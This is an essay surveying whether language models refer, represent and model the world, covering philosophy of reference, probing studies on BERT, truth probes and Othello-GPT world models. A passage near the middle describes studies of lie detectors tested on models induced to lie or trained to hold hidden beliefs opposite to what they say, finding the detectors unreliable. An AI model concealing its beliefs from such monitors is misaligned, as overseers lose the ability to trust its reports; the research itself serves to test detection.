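If P means "true" and Q means "false", then ∘ means "and", because the result is true only when both inputs are true. If the meanings of P and Q are swapped, ∘ means "or", because the result is false only when both inputs are false. The relations among the symbols are the same in both cases. More symbols and relations would rule out many such alternatives, but perhaps not all. Two communities might reason about "water" in the same way while the word refers to a different substance in each.

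Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. This is reasonable for "justice", but for "water" it implies that relations within the system are only part of the meaning, and it does not explain how a model could acquire the rest.

### Reference through a word's history

In the 1970s, philosophers developed an account in which a word's reference does not depend on what the speaker has experienced or believes. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone because its use traces back, through a chain of speakers, to the occasion when that person received the name. Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "elm". Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023).

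In one thought experiment, ants leave trails in the sand that happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a logic student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credited him with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved. The ants have said nothing about anyone, but Luke has made a false statement about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano actually fits Gödel, so that belief cannot be what makes the name refer to Peano. On this account, Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

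Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers and lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have believed the same things about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids their communities had been talking about. People can also rely on experts for what a word refers to, so someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

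Mandelkern and Linzen use this account to answer the claim that models have only form. The words in a model's training text have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model has access to those things. If a model belongs to the relevant linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano just as Luke's does. They argue that a model's fluent use of language is some evidence that it belongs to that community, but do not claim to have proved it.

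Their conclusion concerns only the words, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to Peano. Luke's example suggests that reference requires far less than understanding, since he can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing true about him. The causal-historical account is also most convincing for names and words for substances. It explains less about words like "unfair" or "although", which have histories of use but no object at the start of the chain.

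A common objection is that borrowing a name requires an intention. In one of Kripke's examples, someone hears about Napoleon and gives his name to a pet aardvark. The name now refers to the aardvark, even though its history leads back to the emperor. So it seems that a speaker must at least intend to use a name for the same thing others use it for, and a language model may have no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be very demanding, because young children refer to things without thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They leave open whether models can have even this minimal intention.

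They cite Gary Ostertag as a philosopher who denies it. His published reply, *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), argues more generally that a word's history does not usually ground its reference. He draws on work about contrastive explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. The button someone presses on a drinks machine explains why it dispensed tea rather than coffee, but not why it dispensed a drink at all. Similarly, the history of "water" might explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. If so, passing that history on to a model would not be enough to make the model's words refer.

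Steffen Koch defends the causal account, arguing that a model can inherit the reference of names from the people who wrote its training text because the training mechanism sustains that reference. This might work in ordinary cases, since a model that used "Napoleon" for an aardvark would predict books about France badly, and training would correct it. It remains an open question whether a process that keeps usage stable can do everything that an intention does. Jessica Pepp's *Reference without Intentions in Large Language Models* (2025) argues more directly that a model's words can refer without intentions.

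Sceptics who doubt that a chatbot's words refer to anything can still accept that chatbots are informative. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues for the view in its title but also explains why the outputs seem meaningful and how people can gain knowledge from them. Tree rings give accurate information about past summers without saying anything, so a model's usefulness does not show that its words refer.

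### Language models as libraries

A language model could also produce meaningful text if it were something like a library. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a "cultural technology", a means of passing on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are nothing more than this. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and their text has meaning only because the human text it derives from does.

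Photocopies are the simplest case of derivative meaning. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty copier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make them. Language models, however, write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald work up from simple statistical models to explain how such sentences could have derivative meaning.

If a program copies single words at random from its training text, each copied "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. But if the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole means nothing, because only chance put those words together. A second program, which takes a human sentence and swaps one name for another, might turn a human-written "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because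 its words inherit their meaning from earlier uses and its structure comes from the human sentence.

Language models do not simply swap names, so the view needs a more general property that passes from training text to output. Grammaticality is not enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility, which they leave undefined beyond clear examples. Their rough test is whether a model would reliably produce intelligible text if trained on intelligible text, and gibberish if trained on gibberish. Language models seem to pass, while word-pair models like Shannon's are borderline. In "Shakespeare wrote plays", a word-pair model connects "plays" to "Shakespeare" only through "wrote", which they think is probably too weak a connection to give a longer sentence a meaning.

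This account supports scepticism about understanding, since it explains how text can be meaningful even if the model has no mind, but it does not support premise P2. Lederman and Mahowald say that word-counting models fall short because they are not sensitive to the right features of their training text. It makes no difference that they were trained on individual words. So even the library view depends on what a trained model does with its data.

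The library view also shows that standards for minds can be the wrong test of whether text has meaning. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that early attempts to show that models use words meaningfully applied theories of mental content, which explain how mental states come to be about things. A model that fails to meet the standards of those theories might still produce meaningful sentences, as a photocopier does.

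### Names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald raise a difficulty for the library view. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give facts about them under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody in the training text called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", so the model could not have copied the reference.

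In a harder version, a model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe the picture using those names. No one could have referred to the picture before the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this systematically, but they expected models to succeed and worked out what that success would imply.

A defender of the library view has to find some other human source for the reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might provide it:

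| Whose intentions | How they might supply reference | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People who rate answers in post-training | Their ratings tie the model's words to the world | Models without this training can probably do the task well enough too |
| Developers | They intend the output to count as language, as a thermometer's maker intends any reading to count as a temperature | An identical model built only to measure how probable sentences are would write the same text |
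| The user | The user intends the new name to refer to whoever fits the description | A program could generate the same prompt at random |
| The reader | The text means what readers would take it to mean | Readers can interpret marks that the wind made in sand just as easily |

They find the appeal to readers most promising. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to design intention instead. It argues, against Koch, that a model's uses of names do not belong to human chains of communication, but that the model's output can still have meaning and be true or false.

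Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to say that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Attributing this intention also predicts how GPT-4 would answer further questions about her. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should take successful cases of new reference as some evidence that models have intentions. Someone who rejects it may find talk of intentions convenient without accepting that the model has any.

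One weakness of the Starlight example is that the text alone may not settle whether the name refers to Robespierre or to his ally Saint-Just, who also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined with him. Consistent answers to later questions would help, especially on points where the two men's lives differed. It would also help to know whether the model had internally selected Robespierre before it wrote the description or only produced facts that fit a revolutionary. Without such evidence, a defender of the library view can say that the new name gets whatever reference it has from the familiar words around it.

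### Whether thought needs senses

Neither inherited reference nor derivative meaning shows that a model understands what it writes. Lisa Miracchi Titus argues in *Does ChatGPT Have Semantic Understanding?* (2024) that the way these systems work gives reason to doubt that they understand. Developers build them to exploit statistics about which words occur together, and she denies that their output's resemblance to meaningful speech is good evidence of understanding. As with other arguments from training, a sceptic needs further evidence to show that understanding is absent.

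Many sceptics cite a language model's lack of senses as evidence that its words do not refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen test this idea by imagining Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, where his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to hold conversations and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy has a human brain, and presumably wants to get out. His case suggests that isolation does not prevent reference, but it does not show that a language model has whatever else allows Izzy's words to refer.

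In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without any capacity to sense. Mathematics is the most natural subject for such a being, since proving that there are infinitely many primes does not seem to require seeing or touching anything. Chalmers accepts that a lack of senses would seriously limit what a being could think about, so a pure thinker might reason about numbers but have no idea what red looks like. He claims that language models' lack of senses does not by itself prove that they can't think, though he does not argue that they do.

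## What makes an internal state a representation

Chalmers's pure thinker would need internal states that are about something, such as prime numbers. A language model has internal states too, but a state can vary with something, or even resemble it, without being about it. Researchers with a network's weights can read and alter any of its activations, so they can test whether a particular state is a representation if they have an exact definition of one.

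Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns them into experiments. She divides a system into two parts. The first turns an input s into activations h(s), and the second turns those activations into an output. The system also has a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z of the inputs, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, if they meet these conditions:

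(1) Information: the activations carry information about Z.

(2) Use: the system uses that information to perform D.

(3) Misrepresentation: the activations for a particular input can be wrong about Z.

Harding intends these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete theory. She includes the third condition to explain failures. In one of her invented examples, a model rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state of the model stands for parts of speech and has the wrong value for this word.

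*Representation in large language models* (2025) omits the third condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still serve a system well on a particular task. Sailors, for instance, can find their position from the stars with tables that treat the earth as the centre of the universe. The paper also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because that makes claims about what a model represents less general. On the first objection, a system can succeed without accurate representations, but a state can be mostly inaccurate only if it is capable of error.

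### Correlation and selection

Suppose certain nerve cells in a frog fire when a small dark thing flies past, and their firing makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The thing is a fly 95 per cent of the time and a bee the rest. The firing carries information about flies because it makes the presence of a fly 95 per cent probable, but it makes the presence of "a fly or a bee" certain. If a state represented whatever it correlates with best, these cells would represent flies-or-bees, and firing at a bee would not be a mistake. Any mistake could be reclassified as correct in this way, so correlation alone cannot explain how a state could misrepresent something. Adding the use condition doesn't help, because the frog snaps at both insects in the same way.

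Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan argued in the 1980s that what a state represents depends on how the system came to have it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies the philosopher Nicholas Shea's more recent version of this idea to language models. On Shea's account, a behaviour succeeds when it has the kind of result that helped to establish it. Natural selection, learning from feedback, or a contribution to the individual's survival can establish a behaviour. Frogs snap at small dark flying things because those their ancestors caught were usually flies, which fed them. The frog's task is therefore to catch flies, and it is an error when its cells fire in response to a bee, however often that happens.

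This history does not fully settle what the frog's internal state represents. The frog's ancestors survived because they caught flies and also because they caught food, so a frog that swallows an edible bee has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents food. The account also implies that an exact copy of the frog, assembled by chance, would represent nothing because it would have no history, which many philosophers find hard to accept. This second problem matters less for neural networks, since every trained model has a history of learning from feedback.

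### The test on grammatical number

The agreement task from the grammar experiments is a simple test of Harding's conditions because the right verb form depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) looked for this information in BERT, the model that learned by filling gaps. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and checked whether BERT preferred the right form.

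They began by decoding. A probe read the 768 activations for one word at one layer, written r, and estimated whether the word was singular:

P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

Here the probe learns a list of weights θ and a constant b, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probes recovered almost all the information about grammatical number for nouns at every layer. They recovered none at the position of the hidden verb at first, because the marker that hides a verb is the same for singular and plural. The information then built up and was nearly complete by the middle layers.

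This establishes only the information condition, which is easy to meet. Lasri and colleagues cite a proof that, under a weak assumption, a model's activations carry as much information as the sentence. A sufficiently complex probe might therefore extract almost any property of the sentence by computing it from that information, even if the model does not. Simple probes reduce that risk, but they can still find information that the model never uses.

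The next step is erasure. Lasri and colleagues removed the part of the activations that lay along the probe's direction:

r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ

In an invented example with only two activations, r = (2, 1), θ = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0. The probe's score is 2, so it gives "singular" a probability of 0.88. Subtracting 2θ from r leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The probe can now only guess, but the part of r at right angles to θ is unchanged. After removing the first probe's direction, the researchers trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no probe of this kind could recover number.

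Erasing number made agreement break down, and accuracy fell most where the erasure destroyed the most information. Erasing it at the noun lowered accuracy only in the first eight layers, and erasing it at the hidden verb lowered accuracy only after the ninth, which suggests that the information had moved from the noun to the verb by then. Most of it travelled indirectly, since accuracy fell by about 10 per cent when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb position from attending to the noun, but by up to about 40 per cent when they stopped every token from doing so.

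Erasure might also damage a network in ways unrelated to number. To check for this, the team removed the verbs' number directions from the nouns, and the nouns' number directions from the hidden verbs. Neither change had much effect, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. The result also shows that BERT has separate codes for the number of nouns and verbs, so a researcher who found one code would have been wrong to assume that the model used it everywhere.

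These results support the use condition, although a version of the frog problem remains. Most English plurals end in "s", so a code for that ending would carry much the same information, and erasing it would do similar harm. The almost perfect decoding makes this explanation unlikely, but a test on words such as "children" and "bus" could rule it out more directly.

Correction, the last step in Harding's method, tests for misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly prefers "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and a probe reads the state at the verb as singular. A researcher changes the activations just enough for the probe to read plural. If the model now prefers "are", the wrong value explains the mistake. If it still prefers "is", the mistake has another cause, perhaps in a later layer. Lasri and colleagues' experiments cover decoding and erasure but not correction. They cite an earlier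 study, *Under the Hood* (2018) by Giulianelli and colleagues, which used probes to investigate and improve how a recurrent network tracks agreement.

BERT was trained only to predict hidden words and whether one passage followed another, but it acquired a state that carries information about grammatical number, and it uses the state for that information. Anyone who says that predictive training produces no representations at all must argue that this state cannot be wrong, which looks hard to defend because the model sometimes gets agreement wrong. But grammatical number is a property of language. Bender and Koller's octopus could likewise represent patterns in telegraph signals, and they doubted whether it could represent objects such as coconuts.

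### From text to the world

The philosopher Patrick Butlin doubted in 2021 that next-token prediction could give a model's states the function of tracking anything outside text. An example from Williams shows why someone might doubt this. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people don't hear about it for a while and keep writing "Warsaw". A model that also answers "Warsaw" predicts the text correctly but names the wrong capital. Pre-training compares the model's output only with the token that came next, so it would reward "Warsaw" even though the answer is false. By Shea's standard, a base model's task is therefore to produce probable text.

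In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that networks face a version of Harnad's problem. The vectors in a language model are less arbitrary than Harnad's symbols, because words with similar uses have similar vectors, but they still come entirely from text. The paper distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. Referential grounding connects a state to the thing it is about. The others are connections to perception and movement, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, and to a body of knowledge. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding matters to Harnad's problem, and that post-training on human ratings can provide it.

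In Williams's example, well-informed raters would mark down "Warsaw" because it was no longer Poland's capital. That fact would then affect the model's weights through the raters, and the model would stop giving the answer because it was false. Williams takes the same view of post-training. By Shea's standard, a model with this history has the task of giving correct answers, and its states can acquire the function of tracking capitals. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that such states can be about the world, and set aside whether the model understands anything.

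Their argument is weaker where raters are mistaken. Raters who had not heard about the move would keep rewarding "Warsaw". The feedback fits both a model that tracks the facts and one that tracks what raters believe, much as the frog's history fits both a state that represents flies and one that represents food. Automatic checks in mathematics and programming avoid this problem, but they don't connect a model with places like Poland.

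Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They are not necessary if post-training can ground a model that has only received text. Images are not sufficient either. In one common training method, the model receives a picture and a caption and predicts whether that pair occurs in the data. If people usually labelled photographs of alligators "crocodile", this training would reward the model for making the same mistake. The picture adds a second kind of element, but the model is still learning which elements go together. A body would not be enough either, since the frog's eyes and tongue did not settle whether its cells represented flies.

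Bender and Koller, by contrast, don't apply their argument to models trained on text paired with photographs. Both positions allow that pictures give a model information about what coconuts look like, but they differ on whether that information is enough to make the model's states about coconuts.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a pattern of activation that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The pattern became strong whenever the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was an image or a description in any of several languages. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, which addresses the frog problem more directly than decoding does. When the researchers amplified the pattern, the model turned every conversation to the bridge and even named it as the McDonald's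 food with the most calories.

Amplifying the pattern clearly affects what the model writes, but this doesn't yet show that the pattern's connection with the bridge explains the model's correct answers in ordinary use, as the use condition requires. Beckmann and Queloz also note a continuing debate over whether the technique that finds such patterns identifies the units a network actually uses.

### Structural match

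A state might also represent the world by resembling it, as a map does. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with outside things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Rats have brain cells that each respond to a particular place, and the cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal. Language models contain structural correspondences too, such as the arrangement of colour words that Piantadosi and Hill cite.

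Williams warns that such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. A match can also be indirect. If people use "navy" and "turquoise" in ways that reflect how the colours look, a model that mirrors only how the words are used will also mirror how the colours look.

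For this reason, Williams holds that a structural match can give a state its content only if the system exploits the match. Later processing must respond to the internal relation, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the thing represented. He finds some evidence of the first condition in Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who found that a model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector to its activations, and that adding the same vector elsewhere turned "China" into "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so it is at most part of the mechanism.

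To test the second, researchers would need cases where the facts differ from the most common word pairings. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often. Researchers could shift a model's activations towards the true pairings of countries and capitals, or towards the most common word pairings, and see which shift improves its performance more. They would measure performance by text prediction for a base model and by correct answers for a model post-trained for accuracy.

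Even a base model could rely on the true pattern. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the actual capitals and then change them. The overall task would still be to predict text, but one step would track the world. Butlin's doubt therefore applies more strongly to the system's task as a whole than to its parts. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, likewise reject the inference that a model does not represent the world because it was trained only to predict the next word.

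The closest experiment that Williams discusses is by Chen, Gan and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied depth in Stable Diffusion. They used probes to find activations related to latitude and longitude, then shifted the activations for a city's name away from the values for its real position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the activations towards the correct values helped only slightly. These were base models, so on Williams's account the team should have scored their answers by their probability as text, not by their geographic accuracy. The team also did not compare the effect with that of shifting activations towards or away from a pattern based on word use. Williams concludes that a text-only model could represent the world through structural match, but that further experiments are needed to find out whether any does. His argument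 is enough to show that a model trained on text does not necessarily represent only text.

### Probes for truth

A probe that reliably separated true statements from false ones would be a first step towards refuting Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who deny that language models track what is true. Azaria and Mitchell reported such probes in 2023, with good accuracy even on subjects left out of the probes' training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the work on Meta's LLaMA 30b and obtained similar results. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would score roughly 50 per cent. The ranges below cover probes at three layers.

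| Subject | Ordinary statements | Negated, no negations of this kind in training | Negated, after training on negations from the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Five of the six probes did worse than chance when they had not been trained on negations. Their scores fell between the roughly 82 per cent expected of a probe that tracked truth as well on negated facts as on ordinary ones, and the roughly 18 per cent expected of a probe that ignored the word "not" and so was wrong wherever it had previously been right. Training on other negations improved the scores only modestly, even though the training set now also contained the ordinary version of every statement in the test. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some property that correlates with truth in the original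 statements but not more generally.

They also tested a method, developed by Burns and colleagues, that requires no labels. It gives a probe pairs consisting of a statement, x⁺, and its negation, x⁻, and trains it to make its two probabilities add up to 1 without both being near 0.5:

loss = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The probes achieved a low loss but were only 50 to 57 per cent accurate, and many had learned only to detect negation. A probe that gives every ordinary statement a probability of 0.97 and every negated one 0.03 has a loss of 0.0009 but is right about half the time. Better ways of disguising the negation might prevent this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties pass the same check. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed adds up to 1 with the probability that it is false or not commonly believed.

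Even an accurate probe might not show what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The investor makes excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions, and the uncle doesn't use them when he buys shares. Likewise, a probe's output may be information that the probe computes from the activations but the model never uses.

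Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four conditions for a belief-like state in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The state should usually be accurate, fit logically with the model's other belief-like states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The earlier results show why a state has to meet these conditions together. The labelled probes were accurate on ordinary statements but failed on negations, while the unlabelled ones were consistent but barely better than guessing. Meeting all four conditions would still leave open whether a model has beliefs in the full sense.

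A failed probe does not show that a model has no state that tracks truth, because the probe may have detected the wrong property. The later *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes probes that generalized well from one collection of statements to another, but it also finds that the directions these probes rely on are sensitive to context.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the problem remains. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested them on 13 models trained so that their hidden beliefs were the opposite of what they said. He verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. The detectors that used activations or output probabilities became much less accurate on these models.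 Only a detector that used the written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 0.82 across lies and honest answers, but the verification method gave it an advantage by favouring beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

The other paper, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), concerns role-play, in which a model may write falsehoods because they suit a character. The researchers had three models play characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at telling correct from incorrect answers given by the same character, where a probe cannot rely on the character's description because it is the same for both answers. Von Klinski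 and colleagues call for training data in which truth varies independently of the properties that usually accompany it. This resembles Williams's proposal for capitals, where a case like Canberra and Sydney can distinguish a state that follows the facts from one that follows what people tend to write.

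## Models of the world inside predictive systems

It is hard to check how well a language model's internal states match the facts, because nobody can write down everything its training text describes. Board games and street maps are easier to check, because researchers know every rule and every possible position. They can train a model only on sequences of moves or turns and measure how much of the game or map it has learned. If P2 is true on its narrow reading, such a model should learn which moves or turns tend to follow which, but nothing about the board or the streets.

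### Three standards for a world model

Researchers use the term "world model" for very different things. Building on work by Yildirim and Paul, Millière and Buckner start by defining a minimal world model as a representation of the things, relations or processes in a system's surroundings that preserves their structure and affects what the system does. As in Williams's account, the system's success has to depend on this structural match.

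A coherent world model also satisfies the constraints that hold across the whole domain. If two routes lead to the same street corner, a coherent map shows both ending at the same place, with the same onward streets. A simulating world model is one the system can run without acting. With such a model, the system can work out where a route would lead before taking it, infer a cause it has not observed, or compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

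Coherence and simulation are separate requirements. For example, a driver could try out routes in her head using a faulty map, or follow a perfect map turn by turn without trying out any route in advance.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

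Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules, and nothing in its 60 tokens indicated which squares were adjacent. On new games, the move to which it gave the highest probability was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To check that it had not memorised games, the team trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02 per cent.

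The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. Their best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. These probes were small neural networks, which left some doubt about whether the network or the probe had computed the board state. Simple linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time.

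Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt by training linear probes to detect a different property. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc changes with every turn. Earlier linear probes had reached only about 75 per cent accuracy because they were trained to detect black and white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 per cent accurate.

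Both teams also changed the activations to test whether the network used its board. Suppose Black is about to move, C4 is black, D4 is white and E4 is empty. Black can play E4 because that traps the disc on D4. If a researcher keeps the input moves the same but alters the activations so that the probe reads D4 as black, a network that relies on its internal board should stop treating E4 as legal, unless another line allows the move.

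Li and colleagues made 1,000 such changes and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Changing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

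The impossible boards are the experiment's strongest evidence because no training game could have led to them. A record of which moves had followed which could not supply the right answer, so Othello-GPT meets the minimal standard. Another team found similar evidence in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99 per cent accuracy.

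### Many local rules

Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual units in 2024 found that it works out the state of the board using many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board, although they could not rule out that it also uses a more general procedure. One rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. The rule does not apply to other rows, and it gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 should be recorded as the other player's. Later layers usually correct the mistake.

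Nanda and colleagues had already found that the network's internal board did not fully explain its predictions. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board was complete, and this became more common as the game went on. When few squares are left, a shortcut may be enough to find the legal moves. But changing the board in late positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both.

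Millière and Buckner take the patchwork of rules as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a coherent world model, but a transformer may need a patchwork for this task. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer that updated the board after each move, as a person can, would need about as many layers as the game has moves, which is up to 60. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to work out the board from the whole list of moves in a few steps, with many calculations running in parallel. Those calculations could still produce a consistent board, so testing for coherence means checking whether their results agree with one another.

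### A test for coherence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised such a test for any world that consists of a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A model recovers such a world if, for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q,

Lᵐ(s) = Lᵂ(q)

Here Lᵂ(q) is the set of continuations the world allows from q, and Lᵐ(s) is the set the model treats as possible after s. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the world if and only if it always correctly predicts which single tokens can come next. This result poses a difficulty for P2, because in a world of this kind, a model that perfectly captured which elements can follow which would behave exactly as if it had the complete map or rulebook.

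Real models never predict perfectly, and near-perfect prediction of the next token is much weaker evidence of a world model than perfect prediction would be. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a column is rarely full. It would pass a test of legal moves without any information about the game.

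Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead. They measure whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and whether it finds the continuations that distinguish two different states. They apply both measures to Othello-GPT and to models they trained on taxi trips in Manhattan.

The taxi models learned from routes across a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random wandering. All three almost always proposed a legal next turn. The first model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of trips between pairs of places it had not seen in training. Probes also identified the current intersection from the models' activations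 more than 90 per cent of the time.

The coherence scores were much less impressive. In the table, 1 is perfect.

| Training sequences | Same position, same continuations | Different positions, different continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes in varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random wandering | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
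| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The measure in the middle column is strict. For each pair of sequences, the researchers sampled 30 continuations, and any continuation that the model allowed after one sequence but not the other counted as a failure. They treated a continuation as allowed if every token in it had a probability above 1 per cent, so a turn with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other could count as a failure. The wandering model scored perfectly when tested only one turn ahead. Still, the true map would score 1 on the strict measure, and the network trained on random Othello games came close.

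Nanda and colleagues decoded the board from that network. Millière and Buckner cite the paper by Vafa and colleagues as further evidence that the network is incoherent, but the paper's results support this only for the network trained on championship games. The network trained on random games behaves almost exactly as a coherent model of Othello should, even though it seems to use many local rules to do so.

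### Detours in Manhattan

To visualize the incoherence, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that each taxi model's directions implied. They kept the real intersections and added an invented street only when a route could not fit the real streets. The map from the wandering model had streets that passed over other streets and streets labelled north-west that headed east. The researchers built this map from trips between random pairs of places, and a fifth of the model's routes contained an error. When they introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the strange streets.

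The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal turns that still left a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 per cent to about two thirds. When they replaced 10 per cent, fewer than one route in ten was valid. After a detour, the taxi is at another corner with the same destination, and the model could probably have directed a new trip from there. But no shortest route in training contained a detour, so the list of turns so far was unlike anything the model had learned from.

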